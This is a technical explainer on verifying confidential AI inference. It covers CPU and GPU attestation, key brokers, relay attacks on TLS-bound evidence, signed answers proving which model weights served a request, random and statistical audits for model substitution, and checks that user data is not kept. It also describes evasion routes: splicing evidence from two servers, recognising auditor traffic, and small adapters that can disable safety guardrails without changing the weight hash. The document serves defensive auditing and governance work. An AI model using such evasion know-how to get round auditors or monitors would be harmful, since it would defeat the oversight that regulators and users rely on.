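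A verifier should decide in advance how to treat a certificate that NVIDIA has put on hold. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in the company's attestation results, has a separate warning for this. The verifier should also decide what to do when the status service does not reply. The safe choice in that case is to reject the evidence, because an operator who controls the server's network can block a query sent from there.

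**Reference values.** The GPU's report has 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU's circuit board. The verifier uses these versions to download two reference integrity manifests from NVIDIA. It checks each manifest's signature, again with its own copy of the root certificate, and compares the records with the values the manifests allow.

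One of these manifests is for the "driver", but it does not cover the driver program that runs in the virtual machine. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the GPU check still passed after they loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. This gap is serious if the verifier looks only at the GPU, because the driver negotiates the keys that protect the prompt and a malicious driver could leak them. Only the CPU's evidence can show whether the driver is genuine.

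**CC mode and debugging.** NVIDIA's results have fields for secure boot and the GPU's debugging status, but version 3.0 of the field list has none for CC mode, so the verifier has to infer it. One sign is that a GPU in developer mode can fail the comparison with the reference values. Software in the virtual machine can also query the driver for the current mode, but the verifier then has to trust that software to report it correctly.

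The CPU has its own debugging setting. When TDX debugging is on, the host can read a virtual machine's private memory, according to *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. A verifier that checks only the GPU's debugging status could therefore accept a machine whose operator can read every prompt.

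The same draft adds a field to GPU reports that states each report's purpose. A GPU can also produce reports for the people who manage the data centre, and the field keeps a verifier from accepting one of those by mistake.

**The virtual machine's measurements.** A TDX quote has one hash for the virtual machine's initial contents, usually its firmware, and four registers for software that loads later, such as the operating system's kernel. NVIDIA has no reference values for these, so a verifier has to get them from whoever built the software image, usually the provider, or from someone who rebuilt it from source code.

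The image should also use a feature such as dm-verity, which makes Linux check every block it reads from disk against a hash fixed in advance. If the CPU's measurements include that hash, they cover the driver too. They cover the model's weights only if the provider arranges it.

What signs this evidence depends on the machine. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, either a dedicated hardware module or software that emulates one signs the reports from Google's virtual machines. A verifier that distrusts the operator should require the hardware signature, because otherwise it also has to trust whoever runs the software module.

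### Releasing the key

Kostal and colleagues recommend that the verifier release secrets only if every component passes. The owner of a valuable model usually relies on a key broker, a server that holds the decryption key and checks the evidence before releasing the key. NVIDIA documents this arrangement with Trustee, an open-source broker that can pass GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verification service.

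CENSUS compares a broker that releases keys over the network with a key that the virtual machine generates itself and locks to its own measurements. The locked key needs no network connection, but nobody outside the machine can revoke it. A machine that relies on a broker cannot start if the network fails. The broker is still the better choice for an auditor or regulator because it can record every release and refuse future ones, although it cannot take back a key that a running machine already has.

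As a safeguard, the GPU will not run any work until software in the virtual machine puts it into a "ready" state, but CENSUS found that the attestation report does not show this state. An outside verifier therefore cannot tell from the report whether anyone completed the checks first.

### Two links the signatures do not prove

**The GPU must belong to this virtual machine.** Suppose a dishonest operator has two servers. Server A runs a confidential virtual machine with a GPU whose CC mode is off, and server B has a GPU with CC mode on. The operator takes the CPU's quote from A and the GPU's report from B. Both signatures are genuine, and both reports can contain the phone's nonce because the operator can send it to both servers. But the blood test would go to the unprotected GPU in A.

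Honest software in A's virtual machine prevents this. NVIDIA's genuine driver agrees on keys with the GPU attached to the machine and collects the report from that GPU. Honest software then stops if CC mode is off. The link between CPU and GPU therefore depends on check 7, specifically on whether the virtual machine's measurements cover the driver.

Intel's attestation service can check the CPU and up to eight GPUs in one request and return one signed result. Intel recommends this over checking the GPU alone, which it calls incomplete. But even if the CPU and GPU both pass, the combined result does not by itself show that the GPU is attached to the attested virtual machine. Kostal and colleagues define a separate field for this link, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The field is optional, and a cautious verifier should treat a missing or "unknown" value as a failure.

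Their draft also assumes that nobody adds a GPU after start-up and that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink. When a large model is split across eight GPUs, they do share confidential data this way, so its provider cannot rely on the draft as written.

**The connection must end inside the virtual machine.** Web services often decrypt incoming traffic on a separate computer that distributes it among servers. If the provider controls that computer, it can read the blood test before forwarding it to a properly attested machine. To prevent this, the virtual machine usually creates its own key pair and puts a hash of the public key in the quote's 64-byte field. The phone then checks that the server it is connected to uses the same key.

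### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried the whole procedure on early-access Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100 GPUs, and published the results in April 2025. Its design worked as follows:

1. The client sends a nonce over an unencrypted connection.
2. A server program in the virtual machine creates a key pair and a certificate. It returns the certificate with a CPU quote that contains the nonce and the certificate's hash.
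3. The client checks the quote's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
5. The server program creates a second nonce for the GPU. It checks that CC mode is on, that the GPU is not in developer mode and that it is ready, and then runs the GPU attestation.
6. The server program sends the result to the client, which validates it with NVIDIA's remote service and applies its own policy.
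7. The client uploads its work.

In step 5, the client delegates the GPU check to software it has already attested. The client does not choose the GPU's nonce, so it depends on the server program to request a fresh report. The client could instead send its own nonce and check the raw report itself. This would protect it from mistakes in the server program's check, but it would still need attested software to confirm that CC mode is on and that the GPU belongs to this virtual machine. Delegation is reasonable for a phone app if someone independent has reviewed the server program. An auditor should also request the raw GPU report with its own nonce, partly so that another expert can repeat the check later.

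The basic procedure worked, but CENSUS had to combine the CPU and GPU checks by hand because Intel's combined service did not work on these machines. Intel now lists combined checking for the H100 and B200 with certain cloud companies, so this problem may no longer exist.

CENSUS also tested how many of the hashes an outsider could reproduce:

| Component | What CENSUS could do |
|---|---|
| Intel's quoting enclave | Rebuild it from source code and obtain the same hash |
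| Intel's TDX module, which isolates the virtual machine | Read its hash, but not rebuild it, because Intel offered no method |
| The virtual machine's firmware | Confirm its hash with a Google tool, but not read the source code |
| The operating system | Build an Ubuntu image and predict one register exactly; it did not try to predict one of the others |

Google's word about the firmware may be enough for a bank. Relying on it is a problem for a verifier that suspects the operator when that operator is Google, because Google wrote the firmware, which runs before everything else in the virtual machine.

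CENSUS found an apparently accidental bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to Intel. It concludes that clients should compare the service's answer with the original quote, since otherwise they are trusting an online service instead of the hardware. CENSUS also found that installing a newer NVIDIA driver than the guide specified crashed the virtual machine. Operators therefore have a legitimate reason to stay on older drivers, so an old version is not necessarily a sign of cheating.

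### The 2026 relay advisories

TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. Some products send the attestation evidence during this handshake. The evidence must be tied to the same keys that later encrypt the user's data. Sardar, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined seven ways of tying evidence to a connection, using ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of security protocols. They report in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that none of the seven tied the evidence to those keys. A client could therefore accept evidence from one machine while connected to another, which is known as a relay attack. The attacker does not need physical access.

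Cocos AI, which makes software for confidential AI workloads, published an advisory about this weakness on 23 March 2026, with a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Edgeless Systems published one for its product Contrast on 29 July, with a severity of 7.4. An implementation adopted by the Confidential Computing Consortium's attestation group had the same weakness, and its maintainers archived it in July.

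The fix is to attest after the handshake and tie the evidence to a secret that only the two ends of the finished connection share. This requires new connection software but no new chips. A verifier should ask a provider which protocol it uses and whether it has made this change, because without it all seven checks could pass while the phone is connected to the wrong machine.

Sardar and colleagues are describing their own discovery. They expect further advisories with scores as high as 9.8, though those scores are preliminary estimates. But the affected vendors acknowledged the main finding, and ESORICS, a European security conference, accepted the underlying paper.

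The CENSUS design attests before the handshake, so these seven results do not directly apply to it. However, it ties the evidence to a certificate rather than to a secret from each connection, so anyone who obtained the certificate's private key could impersonate the server. Repeating the attestation over the finished connection would be sensible.

### NVIDIA's remote service or a local check

The verifier can send the GPU's report to NVIDIA's remote attestation service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed result. NVIDIA calls this option the most secure in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. It is better than running the check on a computer that the suspect operator controls. It is also easy to use, although the client gets no result if the service is down. Intel's combined service depends on NVIDIA's by default, and Intel warns that a long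 delay can cause the nonce to expire before the check is complete.

The verifier can instead run the comparison on its own computer. Intel explains that a local verifier still obtains the reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA and replaces only the request for a verdict. NVIDIA therefore remains the root of trust, but a local check lets the verifier see exactly why a report passed or failed, and keep the evidence and NVIDIA's signed reference values for others to examine. NVIDIA would have to sign a false reference value to approve bad firmware, and that value might later expose it.

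NVIDIA states that it collects IP addresses and the unique identities of the GPUs that people check. A treaty body might not want an American company to learn which machines it is inspecting.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a system for sites with no internet connection. The system stores reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises, under an agreement with NVIDIA. Stored revocation data can be out of date, so the verifier needs to limit how old the data can be.

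NVIDIA's attestation service is adequate for a phone app or an ordinary business customer, but a regulator or treaty body should use its own equipment to check the raw evidence from the machine.

### A worked example: one wrong hash

Suppose an auditor is about to release the decryption key for a confidential set of test questions to a server with an H100 and driver version 550.90.07. The CPU's quote and the virtual machine's measurements pass. On the GPU side, the nonce matches, all five certificates are valid, NVIDIA has revoked none of them, secure boot is on, and debugging is off. But one firmware hash in the GPU's records doesn't match the reference value.

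The auditor should not release the key, even if every other check passes, because a mismatched hash shows only that something changed. The change could be a single harmless setting or a completely different program.

The cause may be harmless. The GPU should run only firmware that NVIDIA signed, so it may be running a genuine version that the manifest does not cover. But a rollback attack also uses genuine firmware, in an outdated version.

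Suppose the operator blames a memory repair. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off faulty memory channels on some Hopper GPUs, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than 550.127.05, including 550.90.07, wrongly treat such a GPU as altered, and says these failures are not a security vulnerability. The operator's explanation is plausible, although a memory repair would be more likely to change a record of the hardware's configuration than a firmware hash.

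The auditor does not have to judge whether the operator is telling the truth. It can ask the operator to install version 550.127.05 or later and then repeat the entire procedure with a new nonce:

- **If everything passes,** the auditor releases the key. The new result says nothing about what the GPU was running before the update. The driver loads new firmware onto the GPU, so the update may also have removed the evidence. The auditor should keep the failed report and distrust any earlier results from that machine.
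- **If the hash is still wrong,** the auditor withholds the key. NVIDIA's guide advises users to stop using a system that keeps failing in production mode with supported software, and to replace it with one that passes.

The auditor should never add the unexpected hash to its list of accepted values on the basis of the operator's explanation. Only a new reference value signed by NVIDIA could justify adding it, and the auditor would still have to trust NVIDIA's reasons for signing.

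### What a full pass does not say

Even if all seven checks pass and both links hold, the chat program could send a copy of every blood test to the provider, because a matching hash does not show that the program keeps the tests private.

The software can also change its behaviour after start-up without altering the hashes that the machine recorded at start-up. For example, it might download new instructions, or an attacker might exploit a flaw in it. Repeating the attestation every hour would reveal that the operator had restarted the machine with different software, but not necessarily that someone had taken over a program that was already running.

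An administrator may be able to read sensitive data inside a confidential virtual machine without exploiting a flaw, even though the machine passed attestation. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that many cloud services use Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, and that its administrators can open a command line with full rights inside the virtual machine. The paper proposes measuring the AI application separately, giving decryption keys only to that application and disabling the functions that copy its memory. This system adds software that someone has to review. A provider with a simpler service could instead remove the administrator's command line from the software image. A reviewer who rebuilt the image could then confirm from its hash that the command line was absent at start-up.

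## Verifying which model answered a request

If all the attestation checks pass, the woman's phone has verified that it is connected to a genuine confidential virtual machine with a GPU in CC mode. These checks don't show which model will process her blood test, so the provider could still be running a cheaper one than it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Cai and colleagues, lists several possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the advertised model, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned version. A provider can also switch models by accident.

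### Why the GPU's report does not identify the model

The claim to prove is that code with hash *C* computed this answer from weights with hash *H*. In symbols, the answer is

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *s*)

where *F* is the serving program, *W* the weights, *x* all the text the model received and *s* the settings. Allen and colleagues call assurance of this kind computational integrity.

The GPU's attestation report covers only firmware and configuration, and the weights reach the GPU later as ordinary data. An H100 therefore produces the same measurements whether it runs a large model, a small one or a weather simulation. Evidence about the model has to come from software in the CPU's virtual machine that handles the weights before the GPU receives them.

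### Building the proof

1. The provider hashes the weights and publishes *H*, along with the source code of its software image and the image's hash *C*.
2. It writes *H* into the image, so that the CPU's measurements cover it.
3. When the virtual machine starts, a loader program hashes the weights and stops if the result is not *H*.
4. The virtual machine creates a signing key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
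5. It puts a hash of the public key and the verifier's nonce in the 64-byte field of the CPU's quote.
6. It signs each answer, or proves at the start of each connection that it holds the private key.

The phone checks this chain backwards. The signature on the answer matches a public key, the quote ties that key to a machine that started image *C*, and image *C* contains a loader that accepts only weights with hash *H*. The phone needs to check the quote only once per key, and then just the signature on each answer, which takes very little time.

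To run a model, the serving program needs the weights, the tokenizer (which turns text into tokens), and a configuration file that describes the model's layers. The provider should therefore list the hashes of all these files in one document and use the hash of that document as *H*. Saving the same weights in a different file format changes *H*, so the provider also has to use one format consistently.

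A model with 120 billion parameters at four bits each takes up about 60 GB. The loader can split the weights into blocks, hash each block, and then hash groups of hashes together until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets several processor cores share the work and lets the loader check each block as it arrives.

**Fixing *H* in the measurements.** If *H* is part of the image, every new model requires a new image and a new *C*. A provider with many models may prefer to use one image and record *H* in one of the CPU's registers at start-up. Software cannot overwrite such a register. It can only extend it:

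new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the new item)

where ‖ means "followed by". The final value depends on every item and their order, so a verifier with the list of items can recompute it. This is more flexible, but a reviewer has to confirm that the loader always records the weights before it serves anyone. For a regulator, the fixed image is easier to check.

The host controls the disk, so if the loader hashes the weights file and then reads it again to load it, the host can swap the file between the two reads. To prevent this, the loader must copy the weights into the virtual machine's private memory, hash that copy and send the same copy to the GPU.

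The serving program must also prevent the weights from being replaced later. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes a route for updating weights in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. NEAR AI, a company that sells TEE-based inference, ran SGLang without setting the password that protects its administrative routes. In November 2026 an attacker reached one of these routes through a flaw in NEAR AI's own software and ran malicious code inside the TEE. Miller's concern is security, but a weight-update route also undermines proof of the model's identity, because someone who can use it can change the model after the loader has checked it without changing the start-up measurements. A provider that wants to prove which model it serves should remove the route from the image.

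**Signing connections or answers.** Proving possession of the key once per connection is enough for the woman herself, because every answer on that connection comes from the attested machine. She cannot use a recording of the connection to convince a regulator, however, since both ends of an encrypted connection hold the same keys and she could have forged the recording. A signed answer is evidence that she can hand to someone else. The virtual machine would sign

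hash(*x*) ‖ hash(*y*) ‖ hash(*s*) ‖ *H* ‖ nonce

Signing the prompt and a nonce from the phone along with the answer stops the provider from attaching a genuine signature to the wrong request. The signature arrives only when the answer is complete, so a user who reads the text as it appears can't yet verify it. A service can sign both the connection and the answers.

At least one company sells signed answers. 0G (2026), which runs a network of independently owned GPU servers, announced in March that each server creates a key pair inside its TEE, ties the public key to the CPU and GPU attestation, and signs every response. The servers use Intel TDX with H100 or H200 GPUs. None of the three mechanisms in 0G's press release restricts a server to particular model weights. By themselves, they show that an answer came from a TEE, but a verifier would still have to find out whether the software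 inside checks *H*.

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that runs on Intel TDX and an H100. It combines CPU and GPU attestation with a secure client connection and tamper-proof software logs. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the prototype's overhead per request was a single-digit percentage of the time the GPU spent running the model, not counting the overhead of the confidential hardware.

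The signatures do not show that the program used the weights it loaded. A dishonest provider could write a program that loads the right model, forwards the blood test to a cheaper model elsewhere and signs whatever comes back. Someone has to read the source code behind *C* and confirm that every signed answer comes from the loaded weights. This is much easier to confirm if the image blocks outgoing connections.

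### What can change while *H* stays the same

Even if the program is honest, two services with the same *H* can give quite different answers.

| What can differ | Why *H* does not reveal it | How to include it in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the provider's standing instructions to the model | It is text, not weights | Put it in the measured image, or sign its hash with each answer |
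| Adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model | The program loads it from a separate file | Include it in *H*, and have the loader refuse any other |
| Numerical precision | The program can round the weights after checking them | Fix the start-up command in the measured image |
| Sampling settings and limits on reasoning | The user or provider sets them for each request | Sign them with each answer |
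| Filters that block or rewrite answers | They are separate programs or models | Run them in the attested machine and measure them |
| Retrieved text, such as search results | It changes from day to day | Sign a hash of the text that the model received |
| Router that sends requests to different machines | It sits in front of the attested machine | Reject answers without a valid signature for *H* |

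Adapters are the most serious omission for a regulator because they are small and can change a model a great deal. A common design replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. If *W* is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers, while *B* and *A* with a width of 16 together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Ansari cites research showing that further training can disable a model's safety guardrails. An adapter is one way to add such training without changing the file *H* was computed from.

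Numerical precision matters more to a paying customer. A provider can publish the hash of the 16-bit weights, load that file, and have the serving program round every weight to eight bits to save memory. Confidential-container software can already prevent this by locking the start-up command. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes attestation that covers the start-up commands as well as the software images.

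Two runs of the same model at the same precision can still produce slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on which other users' requests the GPU is processing. Some serving software can remove this effect. If it also always picks the most likely token, an auditor with access to the model can repeat a signed request on identical hardware and software and expect the same answer.

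A system prompt or a filter can be measured without being published, but then outsiders learn only that it has not changed. If the secret text is short, the provider should hash it together with a long random number. Otherwise anyone can test guesses against the published hash.

For retrieved text, a signature shows what the model received, but not whether the search engine manipulated the results. Ansari found that the four large vendors he surveyed all let models cite retrieved documents, but none provides cryptographic evidence of where the documents came from. In August 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a proposed open format for recording which software ran, which policies applied and which tools an AI agent used. A common format would spare auditors from learning a different one for each provider, but so far the arguments for it come mainly from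 companies with products to sell.

Routing can be legitimate, as when a service openly sends easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. The provider can publish a list of approved hashes and sign each answer together with the *H* of the model that produced it. The user then knows which model answered, and a reviewer can check the routing rule if the router also runs in a TEE.

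### Linking a secret model to the one an auditor tested

Anyone can download an open model and compute *H*. For a secret model, *H* works as a commitment. Someone without the weights learns nothing useful about them from *H*, but the provider cannot later find different weights with the same hash. Anyone who obtains a leaked copy can also use *H* to confirm that it is genuine.

The auditor's report should state which tests the model with hash *H* passed and on what date. A phone can then compare *H* with the hash in each signed answer. The comparison only helps if the auditor knows that the tested model had that hash. If the auditor tested the model through an ordinary API, the provider could have served one model during the test and published the hash of another.

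The auditor has two better options. It can inspect a computer at the provider's premises and use it to hash the weights, or it can run the tests on an attested machine whose loader checks *H* and whose signature covers the results. With the second option, the auditor never needs to see the weights.

A provider that encrypts its weights should hash them after decryption, inside the TEE. A hash of the encrypted file is a weaker commitment because with AES-GCM, the cipher described earlier, someone who chooses the keys can construct a file that decrypts to different contents under two different keys.

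The harder problem is that providers change their models. The auditor may have tested the 16-bit version while the provider serves a 4-bit version with a different hash. An attested conversion program could read the weights with hash *H*₁, write the compressed weights with hash *H*₂, and sign a statement linking the two. PAL\*M, a research system for attesting properties of models, addresses related problems. The signed statement would show only where the 4-bit model came from. Compression can change the model's behaviour, so the regulator has to decide which conversions require a new test. The simplest rule is for the auditor to test exactly the files the provider will serve.

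### Catching substitution with random checks

A provider may sign most of its answers honestly and send a small share of requests to a cheaper, unattested model. If customers' software does not check signatures, nobody will notice. An auditor can look for this by sending ordinary-looking requests and checking that each answer has a valid signature.

If the provider substitutes another model on a fraction *p* of requests at random, the probability that one check misses the substitution is 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* independent checks catch at least one case is

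1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*:

| Share of requests substituted | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An auditor can easily send a few thousand requests. If the auditor finds no substitution in 300 checks, that rules out a substitution rate of 1% or more with about 95% confidence. A service with 100 million requests a day could still be substituting almost a million answers daily.

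The calculation also assumes that the provider cannot tell test requests from ordinary ones. If it recognises 90% of the auditor's requests and treats those honestly, only 30 of the 300 checks can detect cheating, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to 26%. If it recognises all of them, the chance is zero. The provider can recognise an auditor by its payment details, its network address, or questions that look like a test. The auditor should therefore use accounts that ordinary people opened, spread its requests over time, and match the length and subject matter of ordinary requests.

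A provider might substitute another model only at peak hours, in one country or for long conversations, and an auditor who never samples those requests will not detect it. Real users can cover these cases if their software forwards the signatures, but not the conversations, to the auditor.

The provider must sign every answer. If it signs only on request, it can tell which users are checking and send everyone else to a cheaper model.

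### A client that refuses unattested answers

The woman's phone can check every request instead of a sample. It can refuse to send her blood test until the connection passes attestation for an approved *C* and *H*, and discard any answer without a valid signature. If a provider sent 1% of requests to an unattested model, those requests would produce visible errors, and someone who asks 30 questions a day would see one about every three days. The provider could still refuse to answer, but it could not pass off another model's answer as the approved model's.

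A strict client protects each request, while an audit only estimates how often a provider cheats across all its users. The strict client is better for a hospital or a government department that controls its own software. Its main drawback is that an expired certificate or an unavailable verification service can stop all work. It also does little for people who use the provider's website, because the provider supplies the code that does the checking.

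Attestation checks offer little protection if nobody enforces them. Phala sells only TEE-based inference, but Miller reports that a Phala server breached in 2026 was running in a developer bypass mode. A strict client should have rejected that server if the attestation evidence revealed the mode.

A regulator will usually need both methods. It can require large customers to run strict clients, and it can use random checks for everyone else. Both methods require the provider to offer attestation.

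### What providers offer

In September 2026, Ansari published a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage. He rates each as currently deployable, near-term (roughly two to three years), requiring R&D (roughly five to ten years) or speculative. He rates fifteen as currently deployable, including usage records and rate limits, and TEE attestation of inference as near-term. The R&D category includes a certificate for each answer that names the input, the weights and the TEE. This is essentially the signed answer described above.

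Ansari also examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, saved on 22 May 2026. None of the four offered API users attestation of the machine that runs the model. Google and Amazon rent out TEEs but had not connected them to their own model services. Anthropic and Google sign their models' reasoning, which lets them recognise it when a customer sends it back, but an outsider cannot use the signatures to determine which weights produced it. Ansari attributes the lack of attestation to the vendors' product decisions, not to missing technology.

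OpenAI has since started to change this. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company announced a pilot with a small group of business customers, in which its models run in "attested confidential environments". According to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), OpenAI is preparing more computing capacity but has given no date for a wider release. Both reports present the service as a way to keep customers' data private. A pilot customer who also wants to know which model is answering would need to find out whether the attestation covers the weights.

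Other companies have moved faster. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault product in September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the whole serving stack for independent auditors to examine. Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already sell TEE-based inference. Until 11 November, OpenRouter, which distributes requests among AI providers, sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, according to Miller. That is a real commercial load, but at most 0.3% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that OpenRouter handles daily.

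Ansari's finding therefore still holds for most customers of the four large vendors, with OpenAI's pilot as a limited exception. His near-term rating for TEE attestation looks right, or slightly cautious. Five to ten years seems too long for signed answers, since 0G already sells them and adding a hash of the weights needs no new invention. Making them work for a very large model running on many servers will be harder.

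Ansari rates TEE attestation as only partly effective against a state that runs the service itself, and finds none of the twenty mechanisms he rates adequate against such a state. A company that rents its GPUs from an independent cloud can make a much stronger claim about its model than a government that runs its own data centre.

### Testing from the answers alone

If a provider does not offer attestation, customers can still check its answers for signs of model substitution. Suppose the genuine model returns Lisbon 40% of the time when asked for a random city, and the suspect service returns it in only 10 answers out of 100. The service is very probably running something else. Statistical tests apply this idea to many prompts and many features of the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes an auditor who compares the service's answers with the advertised model's probability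 distribution and tries to keep both false accusations and missed substitutions rare.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested whether such an audit can distinguish a different model from a harmless change in settings:

| What the service actually ran | How often the audit flagged it |
|---|---|
| Same model, slightly different temperature (randomness of word choice) | 8% |
| Same model, very different temperature | 30% |
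| Same model, always choosing the likeliest token | 60% |
| Same model, reasoning effort switched between minimum and high | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

The audit missed 22% of complete substitutions. It rarely flags small changes in temperature, but it flagged a large change in reasoning effort almost as often as a different model. A customer who pays for high effort would want to know about either a change in effort or a different model, but can't tell from a flag which one to complain about. The audit also estimates the share of requests that went to another model. For a complete substitution, it estimated 0.53 when the true share was 1.

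*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) presents a test for relays, businesses that resell access to other companies' models. Its benchmark has 16 models from ten families and includes substitutions within a family, which tend to be harder to spot. It also covers relays that mix genuine and substituted answers.

Statistical tests work without special hardware or the provider's cooperation. They can also detect changes that *H* does not cover, such as a new system prompt. However, they need a trustworthy sample from the genuine model. A relay's customers can buy one from the original developer, but if a secret model is available only from the provider under suspicion, the sample has to come from that provider.

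Statistical tests are also weak against rare substitution. If a provider switches models on 1% of requests, a sample of 300 answers contains about three substituted ones, which are hard to detect because genuine answers already vary at random. A signature check can identify each of the three. A statistical flag is therefore grounds for demanding attestation or moving to a provider that offers it, but a clean result does not prove that the advertised model answered every request.

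## Verifying that user data is not kept or copied

A signed answer shows a user which model read her blood test, but not whether the provider kept a copy. Most providers ask customers to trust them on this, because nobody can search every disk a company owns. Confidential computing can replace that search with an inspection of one program.

### Why a verifier can check this negative claim

The argument goes as follows:

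1. Attestation ties the phone's connection to a key that exists only inside the TEE, so only the attested software can decrypt the blood test.
2. The provider's network equipment and disks therefore handle only ciphertext. Readable copies exist on the phone and inside the TEE.
3. The host cannot read the TEE's memory unless someone breaks the hardware, so a readable copy can leave the TEE only if the program inside lets it out.
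4. A reviewer reads the program and finds that it sends the woman's data only to her phone, in encrypted form.

If all four steps hold, nobody else has a readable copy. Step 2 makes this claim easier to support than a claim about what a provider's other chips are doing. A company can start a secret training run on any chip, but a readable copy of the blood test can reach an unattested server only if the attested program releases it.

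The provider can still store the ciphertext and could decrypt it years later if it ever obtained the key. The software should agree on fresh keys for each connection and delete them afterwards, which provides forward secrecy. A service that saves conversations can encrypt them with a key that only attested software can obtain.

### What the program has to do

Running a program in a confidential virtual machine does not by itself restrict its network connections or what it writes to disk, as Shiina and colleagues point out. A reviewer has to establish each of the following from the code and configuration:

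| Requirement | How a service can meet it | Where leaks tend to hide |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts in logs | Let out only a fixed list of harmless fields | Error messages and crash reports |
| No readable data on disk | Make the system disk read-only and keep temporary files in memory | Caches and saved conversations |
| No unapproved connections | Block all outgoing traffic except to named, attested machines | Network devices that the host adds |
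| No administrator access | Leave out remote login and debugging tools | Maintenance and emergency functions |
| No keys or prompts left in memory | Delete session keys and restart shared programs often | Intermediate results that the model server reuses |
| No outside input that changes the program | Measure every file that the machine loads, or treat it as hostile | Settings that the host supplies at start-up |

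In the first half of 2025, two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, examined code of this kind for Meta in a review of a WhatsApp feature that summarises private messages. Trail of Bits reported its findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group reported its findings in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025). Both found that the service kept no user data after processing, but they also found ways the data could have leaked.

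One problem was that the virtual machine automatically switched on any network card the host offered, although it was supposed to communicate only through a controlled channel. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the card could still send data out, even without an internet address. Meta changed the image so that it no longer creates these network devices.

Another weakness was a settings file that the machine loaded after the hardware had taken its measurements. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a Meta insider could have used the file to make Linux load an extra library into a program. The library could have copied every message to another server while the attestation still passed. The measurements also did not cover the hardware descriptions that the host supplied, so the host could have invented a device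 and given it access to the machine's memory. Meta now restricts the settings and verifies the descriptions at start-up.

A reviewer who read only the chat program would have missed all three problems, so the review also has to cover the operating system, the start-up scripts and any input the host can give the machine.

The model server may save time by reusing intermediate results when two prompts begin with the same words. If it shares these results across users, one customer can sometimes work out from the response time what another has typed. Shiina and colleagues prevent this by giving each user a separate cache.

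Deleting keys protects old recordings only as long as the encryption remains unbroken. In a "store now, decrypt later" attack, which Hess and colleagues list among their findings, someone records traffic today and waits for a quantum computer that can break its encryption. This matters for medical records, which can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

### Finding out what a hash stands for

Providers can offer several kinds of evidence about the code behind an attested hash, and they can combine them:

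| What the provider offers | What an outsider can check | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code with a reproducible build | That the published code produces the attested hash | That reviewers notice hidden or accidental leaks |
| The finished program without its source | That the program has the attested hash, and what its machine code does | That someone does this slow work, and does it well |
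| A transparency log | Which versions the service may run, and when each appeared | That someone examines each version, and that everyone sees the same log |
| A private audit | The auditor's conclusions about one version | The auditor, and the provider's handling of later versions |
| The provider's word | That the software has a particular hash | The provider |

A reproducible build is the best evidence of what the code does, and a transparency log is the best protection against silent updates. Suppose an auditor approves version 4.2 of the chat program and the provider releases version 4.3 the next day. The new version has a new hash, so the phone has to check whether that hash is acceptable. If it relies on the provider for the answer, the provider can approve a special version that copies prompts and serve it only to the woman.

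With a public log, the phone accepts a version only if it comes with proof that its hash is in the log. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for hashing model weights, and publishes the top hash. The proof contains the hashes the phone needs to recompute the top hash from the entry. For a log with *N* entries, that is about log₂ *N* hashes, or 20 for a million entries. The provider can still release a bad version, but it has to leave evidence in the log, where researchers can find it.

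This deterrent fails if the log's operator shows the woman one log and researchers another (a split view). Independent witnesses can prevent this by comparing the top hashes that different people receive. The deterrent also fails if the log lists a hash but nobody can obtain the program behind it. Hess and colleagues therefore advise Meta to commit to a maximum delay between listing a program's hash and publishing the program. If Meta has to keep a security fix secret temporarily, they suggest that an outside reviewer examine the change and publicly attest to the result.

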